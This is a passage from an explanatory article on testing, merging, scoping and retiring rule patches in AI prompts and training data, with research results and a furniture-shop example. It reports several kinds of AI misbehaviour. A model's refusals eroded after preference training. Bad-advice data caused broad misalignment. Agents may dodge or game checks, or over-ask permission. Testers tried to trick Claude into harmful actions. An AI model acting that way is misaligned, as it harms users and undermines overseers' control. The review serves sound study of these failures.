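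Agents wrote all these rules, so the results may not hold for files that people write. A person who adds a patch usually knows which incident prompted it, so people should write fewer rules for imaginary requirements. But a maintainer who always keeps a rule in the prompt, like the agent, can't tell whether it helps, because there are no sessions without it for comparison.

Stronger models may also write better rules. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can infer a general rule from corrections. In one task, an agent counting flight segments learned from feedback that Lufthansa and Thai Airways flights did not count and that ITA Airways flights did. The hidden rule excluded the founding members of Star Alliance, so the agent should also have excluded United Airlines. With GPT-6-Luna, agents mostly added one exception for each correction and solved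 8 percent of the tests with members that the corrections had not covered. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the methods, including ACE, solved 59 to 60 percent. The models in Pham and colleagues' experiments have at most about 31 billion weights, and nobody has repeated those experiments with the strongest current models.

### Tests with and without the whole file

Several researchers have tested rule files for coding agents by removing the whole file. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the researchers measured different things.

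In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026), Lulla, Zhang and colleagues measured speed and the amount of text the model processed. They gave OpenAI's Codex 124 small programming tasks from ten projects, each based on a real change of at most 100 lines, and ran each task with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median output was about 17 percent shorter. They did not test whether the code was correct, although they looked at 50 results to check that the agent had made a serious attempt.

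Gloaguen and colleagues measured whether the code passed tests and what it cost to produce. They ran four agent-model pairs on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written rule files. With those files, the agents' success rate was 2.4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and the average cost per task rose by about 19 percent. With files the agents wrote, the success rate fell by about 2 points, which could also be chance, and the cost rose by 23 percent.

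The two studies conflict on effort but not on correctness, which Lulla and colleagues didn't measure. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with a closely related model, and found that it took more steps with the developers' file, an average of 13.6 instead of 12.1.

Some of the difference comes from what each study counted. Most of the tokens an agent processes are input, including the rule file and the code it reads. A measure of cost includes that input, but a measure of output doesn't. In the experiment by Lulla and colleagues, the median total token count rose by about 1 percent with the file, even though the output became shorter.

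The rest may depend on which instructions the files contain. Gloaguen and colleagues removed one category of instructions at a time from the agent-written files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the testing instructions, each task cost 21 percent less on one benchmark and 16 percent less on the other, with no significant change in success. Agents follow instructions to run tests, and tests take time and money.

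An instruction can also save time. One project in Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) has a rule file warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in almost a quarter less time. This result covers only five tasks, could be chance, and did not appear with Codex. But if some lines add work and others prevent it, two samples of rule files could easily have opposite average effects. Nobody has checked whether this explains the results of Lulla and colleagues.

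Khatri's main experiment compared having no file, having the whole file in the prompt, and having a set of reference pages that the agent could look up. In 288 runs, none of these made a measurable difference to correctness:

| Agent | No file | Whole file in the prompt | Reference pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

The experiment had only 17 tasks, and the agents either always passed or always failed most of them. Khatri estimates that it would detect even a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks. Repeating the same tasks would help much less than adding new ones. In the failures Khatri examined where the agents came close to passing, they had usually made design or programming mistakes that facts about the project would not have prevented.

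Passing tests is also the wrong measure for many rules. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the rule file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. If a team added a rule about uv because agents kept using a different package manager, the rule works even if it doesn't increase the number of tests passed.

### Measuring a patch in training data

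Measuring a training patch this way means retraining the model without it more than once, because even two models trained on the same data differ somewhat.

Including each patch at random can reduce the number of models needed. Suppose a company wants to measure eight training patches, and the scores of models trained on the same data have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If it trains 16 models and includes each patch in a random half of them, the standard error for each patch is about 2 × 3 / √16 = 1.5 points, provided the analysis accounts for the other patches. Leave-one-out would need 72 models for the same precision. Training even 16 versions of a large model is usually not feasible, though. OpenAI audited the reward behind the goblins without retraining, by comparing the scores the reward gave to existing outputs.

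Other researchers try to predict what retraining would show by using training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it contributed to a behavior. One common approach computes the score with the same kind of dot product that describes how a reward in one setting affects behavior in another. The score is high if training on the example would move the weights in the direction that makes the behavior more likely. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that this signal is weak in large models because the effect of one example is spread over a huge number of weights. Its method instead uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text.

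*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) defines the standard measure of attribution accuracy, which also relies on random inclusion. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and use the attribution scores to predict how each model will behave. The measure is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri, traced a real training side effect. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests until its developers trained it on 378,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer marked as better. Afterward, it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. The researchers looked for the pairs responsible:

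1. They collected 150 requests that the model refused before this training and answered after it. For each one, they subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences into a single list of numbers, the probe.
2. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one.
3. They ranked the pairs by how closely these differences pointed in the same direction as the probe.
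4. They removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 percent of the data, and trained the model again.

On 120 other requests, the new model gave 63 percent fewer harmful answers and did no worse on tests of mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless questions. Many of the highest-ranked pairs had a harmful answer marked as better than a refusal. Swapping those labels instead of deleting the pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 percent but made the model slightly worse at mathematics.

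Ranking all the data took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or roughly $30, excluding retraining and building the probe. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and one that asked a language model to grade every pair cost $500. Both reduced the behavior less, although they did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs. To find the 150 requests, the researchers tried 8,000 requests 100 times each on two versions of the model, each with and without the formatting instruction, which produced 3.2 million answers for another model to grade.

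### When the responsible examples are hard to find

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, first tested several attribution methods where they knew the answer. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave in other areas too, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
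|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in activations, based on Goodfire's method | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| A probe trained on invented examples of the behavior | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| A language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 100% | 0% |

The gradient method found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method but reduced the misbehavior much less. A method that finds more bad examples therefore doesn't necessarily find the ones that contribute most to the misbehavior.

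Rosser and Lee then tried to remove seven ordinary habits from a model trained on a mixture of 25,000 examples. For most habits, removing the 10 percent of examples that a method identified as responsible worked no better than removing 10 percent at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the examples contained a phrase telling users that their feelings are valid, but removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say this less often. Training on programming problems alone produced most of the seven habits. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned most of them in earlier training, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring them out. The experiment used a small form of fine-tuning that needs little compute, so full training may behave differently.

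If they are right, a company could probably trace a false refund promise to a particular set of examples more easily than a general reluctance to promise customers anything, because the reluctance may not come from any small group of examples.

Training data can be redundant too, like the shop's two refund lines. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and 45 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that figure, and training on a random 5 percent was enough to produce it. Someone who left out one fifth at a time could wrongly conclude that every part of the data was harmless.

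Attribution scores revealed differences between the examples. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to 40 percent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 percent. The researchers trained 12 models for each comparison to average out chance. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, so a company would have to recompute them for each new model.

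Some side effects may be predictable before any training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels used activation differences in the training pairs to predict how the values a model expresses would change. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes. Such predictions could help a company decide which patches to test fully, but they can't replace full tests.

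A company can avoid much of this work by recording where each training example came from. In Rosser and Lee's test, removing examples by their known source worked as well as the best attribution method. Goodfire also got its largest reduction, 84 percent, by removing data by source. It removed everything written by four of the 20 language models that had produced the answers. If the furniture shop's supplier labels its refund conversations when it adds them, it can later train a second model without them and compare the two.

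## Removing, merging and replacing patches

Once a team has measured a patch, it can do more than keep it or delete it. For the line "never promise a refund", the furniture shop has five options:

| Method | What it means for the refund line | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the patch | Take the line out | The false promises come back |
| Merge it with another rule | Combine it with the line that leaves refund decisions to the returns desk | The new line loses something that one of the old ones did |
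| Load it only where it applies | Add the line only when a conversation concerns a refund | The line is missing from a conversation that needed it |
| Replace it with a check | Have a program stop any reply that promises a refund on an old order | The program also stops correct replies |
| Repair the cause | Get the model's developer to train it to compare dates | The training changes other behavior |

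### Deleting a patch

The clearest example of large-scale deletion is the 80 percent cut to Claude Code's system prompt. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is the transcript of an interview with two of the people responsible, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. They removed examples because newer models did more inventive work without them, and cut back on prohibitions because these could clash with what a user asked for.

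The team also looked for exceptions to each instruction and found some that were right only about 90 percent of the time. One told Claude to always verify a change to a program's user interface, which wastes effort if the user only wants a label reworded. The new version explains why testing matters and asks Claude to run the program after larger changes. Wu was still dissatisfied because it doesn't define what counts as a larger change.

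When Willison asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt change improves the results, Wu answered, "We don't have complete confidence." The team relies on a set of outside evaluations and a larger internal set, which mainly measure whether Claude completes a fully described task and passes the tests. It was still building evaluations for habits that annoy users, such as stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue. Wu and Shihipar gave no scores and didn't say how many tasks the evaluations contained, and Anthropic's article doesn't include these figures either. The team also removed a rule limiting code comments, and tests of whether code works can't measure whether Claude now writes too many.

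Anthropic also moved its instructions for code review and verification from the system prompt into skills, which Claude opens when it needs them, and kept instructions for using tools only in the tools' descriptions. The total guidance therefore shrank by less than the system prompt did.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent in a sample of internal coding tests and cut costs by 33 to 67 percent. OpenAI calls these ranges directional. Its advice on shortening prompts covers repeated instructions, examples and long tool descriptions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of deleting behavior patches.

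OpenAI recommends starting from a prompt that works, removing one group of instructions at a time and rerunning the same evaluations. Removing groups takes fewer tests than removing single lines. But if one line in a group helps and another does equal harm, removing the group leaves the score unchanged, and the team deletes a useful line without knowing it.

Giampieri's tool Cortex tests items by removing them one at a time, and it deletes each unnecessary item before testing the next. This keeps it from deleting both of two redundant lines. Once one of the shop's two refund lines is gone, testing the other shows that it has to stay.

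Giampieri also tested the procedure on four items planted in a harness, where the correct verdicts were known, and it got only two right. It kept a useless skill that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to pass less often without it, and it gave no verdict on another unopened skill. Both errors left unnecessary text in place, which is usually safer than deleting something useful.

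### Merging overlapping rules

Anand and Chattaraj tested an automatic way to merge rules, which they call an instruction compiler. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites a list of instructions once, and the application then uses the new version for every request. The compiler groups the instructions by type, combines those that overlap and, where two conflict, adds a note about which has priority. It may not add or remove requirements. The table shows the change in the share of instructions followed, for lists of 8 to 20:

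| Model following the instructions | Change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +11.0 | 7.9 to 14.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.3 | 1.2 to 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.2 | −4.7 to 2.2 |

The compiler helped the two weaker models and made no reliable difference to the strongest. In a smaller test of nine models from the same three companies, the weaker ones again tended to gain more.

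To find out why compiling helped, the researchers also tested the original list with extra text added and with its order changed. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini followed 20 percent of the original list, 21 percent of both the padded and reordered lists, and 32 percent of the compiled list, so the rewriting itself caused the improvement. For Gemini, padding alone produced 2.9 points of a 5-point gain. Sonnet followed 63 percent of the original list but only 56 percent of the compiled list, 50 percent of the reordered one and 49 percent of the padded one. Teams should therefore run regression tests even after an edit that only reorders rules.

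The compiler is a limited way to reduce technical debt. GPT-5-mini still broke about two thirds of the instructions in the longest lists, and no rewriting can reconcile a 50-word limit with a 150-word minimum. A note can give one rule priority, but the compiler has to choose which one without information about why either exists. The requirements also stay the same, so the team still has to maintain all of them. The team should keep the original list and edit that, because a patch added directly to the compiled text would disappear the next time someone ran the compiler.

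A person who merges rules by hand can also improve them. The shop could replace its two refund lines with one: "Customers can return items for 30 days after delivery. If an order is older, the returns desk decides." This gives the assistant what it needs to answer the owner of the ten-day-old lamp. But the model also has to compare dates, which it got wrong before, so the new line has to pass both the sofa and lamp tests.

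### Loading a rule only where it applies

A rule can't interfere with a conversation that doesn't contain it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns rules from users' corrections, stores each one with its conditions and exceptions, and picks the relevant ones at the start of each turn. The paper's tests used three models, two sets of tasks, and simulated users with fixed preferences. Giving the model only the relevant rules, instead of all of them, lowered the share of responses that violated a preference by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points. The reduction appeared in all six combinations of model and task set, and task scores barely changed.

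In a separate test by the same researchers, giving six models only the relevant rules did not improve compliance. The models followed 55 percent of the applicable preferences with the full list of 29 rules and 54 percent with only the relevant ones. Selecting the relevant rules probably does little for compliance when the list is short, though it still saves tokens.

How a rule gets into the model's context can matter more. When a rule is tied to certain files, Claude Code loads it automatically once the agent reads one of them. With a skill, the agent sees only a short description and must decide whether to open the rest. In Giampieri's trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent opened new skills in 28 of 66 attempts when Claude Code listed them only after the agent had touched a relevant file. When Claude Code listed the skills on every turn, the agent opened them in none of 198 attempts.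 Of the 18 items that Cortex kept over four runs, 16 were file-specific rules.

The rules and skills that Cortex built raised the pass rate on new tasks involving the project's conventions by 55 points, without adding any text that the agent had to read on every turn. The baseline had no rules at all, so this mainly shows that the rules were useful. In one run, Giampieri also put the project's contribution guide, which states the same conventions, into the file that Claude Code always loads. The file-specific rules scored 11.1 points higher than the guide, but the confidence interval reached zero and the wording also differed.

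These results suggest that moving instructions into skills, as Anthropic did with code review, creates a risk that the model won't open them. Anthropic says Claude Code has become very good at loading the right material at the right time, but gives no figures. Anthropic's more advanced models may open skills more reliably than Haiku did.

The furniture shop has no files to tie a rule to, but it could load the refund line whenever the assistant looks up an order. This would be safer than loading it when a customer writes "refund", which would miss someone who asks the shop to take a sofa back. The shop's software can detect an order lookup whatever words the customer uses.

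Selective loading can also cost more. Prompt caching lets model providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they recently processed the same text. If the shop inserts different rules near the top of each prompt, the provider has to process everything after them again and charges more for it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to put stable instructions at the beginning, so conditional rules should come later.

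### Replacing a rule with a check

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns the instructions in a rule file into programs. Some of these programs intercept commands. For example, the rule file for Microsoft's editor VS Code forbids one command for compiling the code. An agent that tries it gets an error message containing the rule and instructions for what to do instead. Other programs search the code for forbidden patterns or check which parts of a project depend on each other. For rules that require judgment, a language model issues a warning but doesn't block anything.

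Sharma had GPT-5.2 attempt 300 bug fixes in 12 projects, using rule files that a language model had compiled from the projects' documentation. With only the rule file, 67.0 percent of the final solutions had no detected violation. The share was 88.3 percent when the agent could respond to checks for rule violations for up to five rounds, and 50.3 percent when another language model reviewed the work instead of the checks. The agent also fixed slightly more of the bugs with the checks (57.3 percent) than without them (53.0 percent).

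The compliance figures come from the same checks that gave the agent its feedback, so they measure how well the agent satisfied the checks, which isn't quite the same as following the rules. People reviewed 384 reports of violations in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8 percent of the reports correct. About one in six was a false alarm, and an agent may have changed acceptable code to clear some of these. The average task took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them.

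Many false alarms come from a deliberate choice to read ambiguous rules strictly. ContextCov treats "Use pnpm", an instruction to install software packages with a particular program, as a ban on three competing programs throughout the project, even if whoever wrote it meant it for only one folder. Sharma argues that false alarms are the better error because a developer can then make the rule more precise, whereas a missed violation stays in the code. That works if a developer is available, but an agent working overnight may get stuck or find a way around the check. Each exception someone adds afterward is also another patch.

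Zhou and colleagues test each check before using it. One model writes examples that obey the rule, break it or fall outside it, and another labels them without seeing the intended answers. The check goes into use only if the two models' labels agree and it handles every example correctly. Otherwise, the rule stays as text if it is clear. Adding checks and asking for revisions lowered violations by about 15 to 16 points on one set of tasks and by 0.7 to 2.7 points on the other, compared with giving the model the relevant rules as text. Claude Haiku 4.5 still violated a preference in 69 percent of its responses on the harder set. Some rules have no reliable check, a model acting as a checker can be wrong, and the system limits how often it asks for a revision.

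A check also catches only the form of a failure that its author anticipated. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, each new check for outdated documentation stopped one kind of error, and a different kind appeared within one to nine days. For example, wrong counts of skills appeared after the check for files that should change together, and references to scripts that no longer existed appeared after the check for wrong counts.

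Adding a check doesn't always make the prompt line unnecessary. The 30-day limit in the shop's refund function blocks late refunds, but it doesn't stop the model from falsely promising them, as the prompt line does. Even if both cover the same event, the line may save time by keeping the model from attempting refunds that the check would block. The shop can test this by removing the line, leaving the check on and counting how often the check blocks a refund.

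### Repairing the cause

A model's developer can correct the training that causes a behavior and then remove the prompt line that suppresses it. OpenAI has corrected the training behind the goblins, but its prompt line against them should stay until a model trained on the corrected data passes the old test without it. The line also has to stay for any older model that customers still use.

Claude Code uses a separate system prompt for each model. The team can then remove a patch for one model without putting the others at risk, but it has more prompts to maintain. A new rule that applies to three models needs three rounds of testing, and the team must remember to retire each prompt along with its model.

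A company that rents its model can sometimes fix the cause of a problem without any training. According to the shop's patch record, the model makes false promises because it doesn't compare the delivery date with the policy. The shop could change its order-lookup function to make that comparison and return "refund allowed: yes" or "refund allowed: no" with the order. The model would no longer need to work with dates, and the owner of the lamp would get the right answer. Anthropic similarly suggests that tools for its newest models have options that show how to use them, such as a list of the three possible states of a task, instead of being explained with examples.

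The change to the order lookup would properly replace the patch, because it removes the cause of the mistake without giving the model another instruction. It takes more work than adding a line to the prompt, but it moves the 30-day policy into ordinary code, where a programmer can test it and change it in one place.

### When removal pays for itself

Suppose a large company has a 60-token rule in a prompt that its assistant reads 10 million times a day. The rule uses 600 million tokens a day. All the prices and probabilities below are invented:

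| Item | Keeping the rule, per year | Removing it, once |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at a cached price of $0.10 per million | $21,900 | |
| Regressions: a 10% chance of one that costs $60,000 | $6,000 | |
| Retesting the rule after four model updates | $2,000 | |
| Testing the prompt without the rule | | $8,000 |
| Gradual release and monitoring | | $2,000 |
| A 5% chance that the old failure returns and costs $100,000 | | $5,000 |
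| Total | $29,900 | $15,000 |

In debt terms, the interest is $29,900 a year and the principal is $15,000, including the risk, so removal pays for itself in about six months. If the company plans to change models in three months, it should probably wait, because keeping the rule until then costs about $7,500 and it would have to repeat most of the tests with the new model anyway.

The result depends heavily on a few assumptions. Without the discount for cached text, at $1 per million tokens, the rule would cost $227,000 a year and removal would pay for itself in less than a month. The table also assumes that the rule never spoils an answer. If it spoils one answer in 100,000, and each spoiled answer costs $5 in lost sales or staff time, keeping the rule costs another $182,500 a year. The cost of spoiled answers is the hardest to estimate and could easily be the largest.

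The token cost hardly matters for the furniture shop. If its assistant reads the prompt 5,000 times a day, a 60-token rule costs about $11 a year, less than an hour of testing. The shop's reason to replace its refund line is that the line causes the assistant to give bad answers to customers with recent orders.

The same figures show how sure the company has to be before it deletes the rule. Over one year, removal is worthwhile if

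$10,000 + p × L < $29,900

where p is the chance that the old failure returns and L is what it would then cost. If L is $100,000, p can be as high as 19.9 percent. If L is $10 million, p has to be below 0.2 percent.

### Rules against rare, serious harm

Ordinary tests can't provide that much certainty. If a model fails at a rate r, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

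r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After three clean runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 percent. After 300, it could still be as high as 1 percent, and after about 3,000, as high as 0.1 percent.

These runs test the rule only if they include the situation it covers. Suppose that situation comes up in one of every 10,000 of the company's calls, or 1,000 times a day. A test on 300 ordinary calls would then miss it 97 percent of the time, and the rule would seem to have no effect. The company needs 300 test cases written around that situation. Even if the model passes all of them, its failure rate could still be about 1 percent, which would mean ten failures a day.

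A patch with no measured effect is worth keeping if it is meant to prevent serious harm and nobody has tested the situation that causes that harm. Cortex partly follows this principle. It doesn't delete an item that never came into use during a test, because a rule for a rare situation looks useless until the situation arises. But it counts a rule as used as soon as the rule loads. A rule against deleting payment records could load whenever the agent opened a billing file, show no effect because no test gave the agent a reason to delete anything, and then qualify for removal.

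Duplicate copies of a safety rule can be removed while keeping the rule itself. OpenAI's advice on shorter prompts recommends stating such a rule once, and includes a sample policy that requires confirmation before purchases and destructive actions. Repeating "ask first" throughout a prompt can make the model ask for permission before safe, routine actions.

A separate safeguard can make a rule less risky to remove. Anthropic says the early Claude Code prompt gave strong guidance to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files, and that it has since dropped many of those constraints. Its coding evaluations would be a weak test of that decision. But Claude Code now has an "auto mode", in which another model judges each action before it happens. In the interview with Willison, Wu said Anthropic had hired outside testers to build situations meant to trick Claude into harmful actions, and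 that auto mode still doesn't catch everything. Auto mode also protects only the people who use it.

A company that wants to remove a rule against serious harm from a prompt should first put any replacement check in place and test it directly, for example by giving it the forbidden command. It can then run the new prompt on copies of real requests, in a setting where the model's actions have no effect. Customers should get the new prompt only after that, starting with a few of them. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends adding tests before changing a prompt in use and releasing the change in stages with feature flags, which turn a change on for some users.

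A gradual release limits the damage but is slow to reveal a rare failure. If 1 percent of the company's calls use the new prompt, the dangerous situation comes up in about ten of them a day, so it takes 30 days to see 300 cases. The company should decide beforehand what result would make it restore the rule. Restoring the rule takes seconds but won't bring back a deleted file, so for irreversible harm, the tests on copied requests matter more than the gradual release.

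The company should delete the switch itself once the release is complete. Grok's offensive behavior returned because an update reactivated old instructions. The company can keep the deleted rule in its version history with the patch record, where a maintainer can find it but no program will load it by accident. Cortex keeps deleted items in a separate folder with the reason for each deletion, and a deleted idea can return only in revised form and under a new name. This prevents people from adding the same useless rule again, but it could make the rule harder to restore if a later model started making the old mistake.
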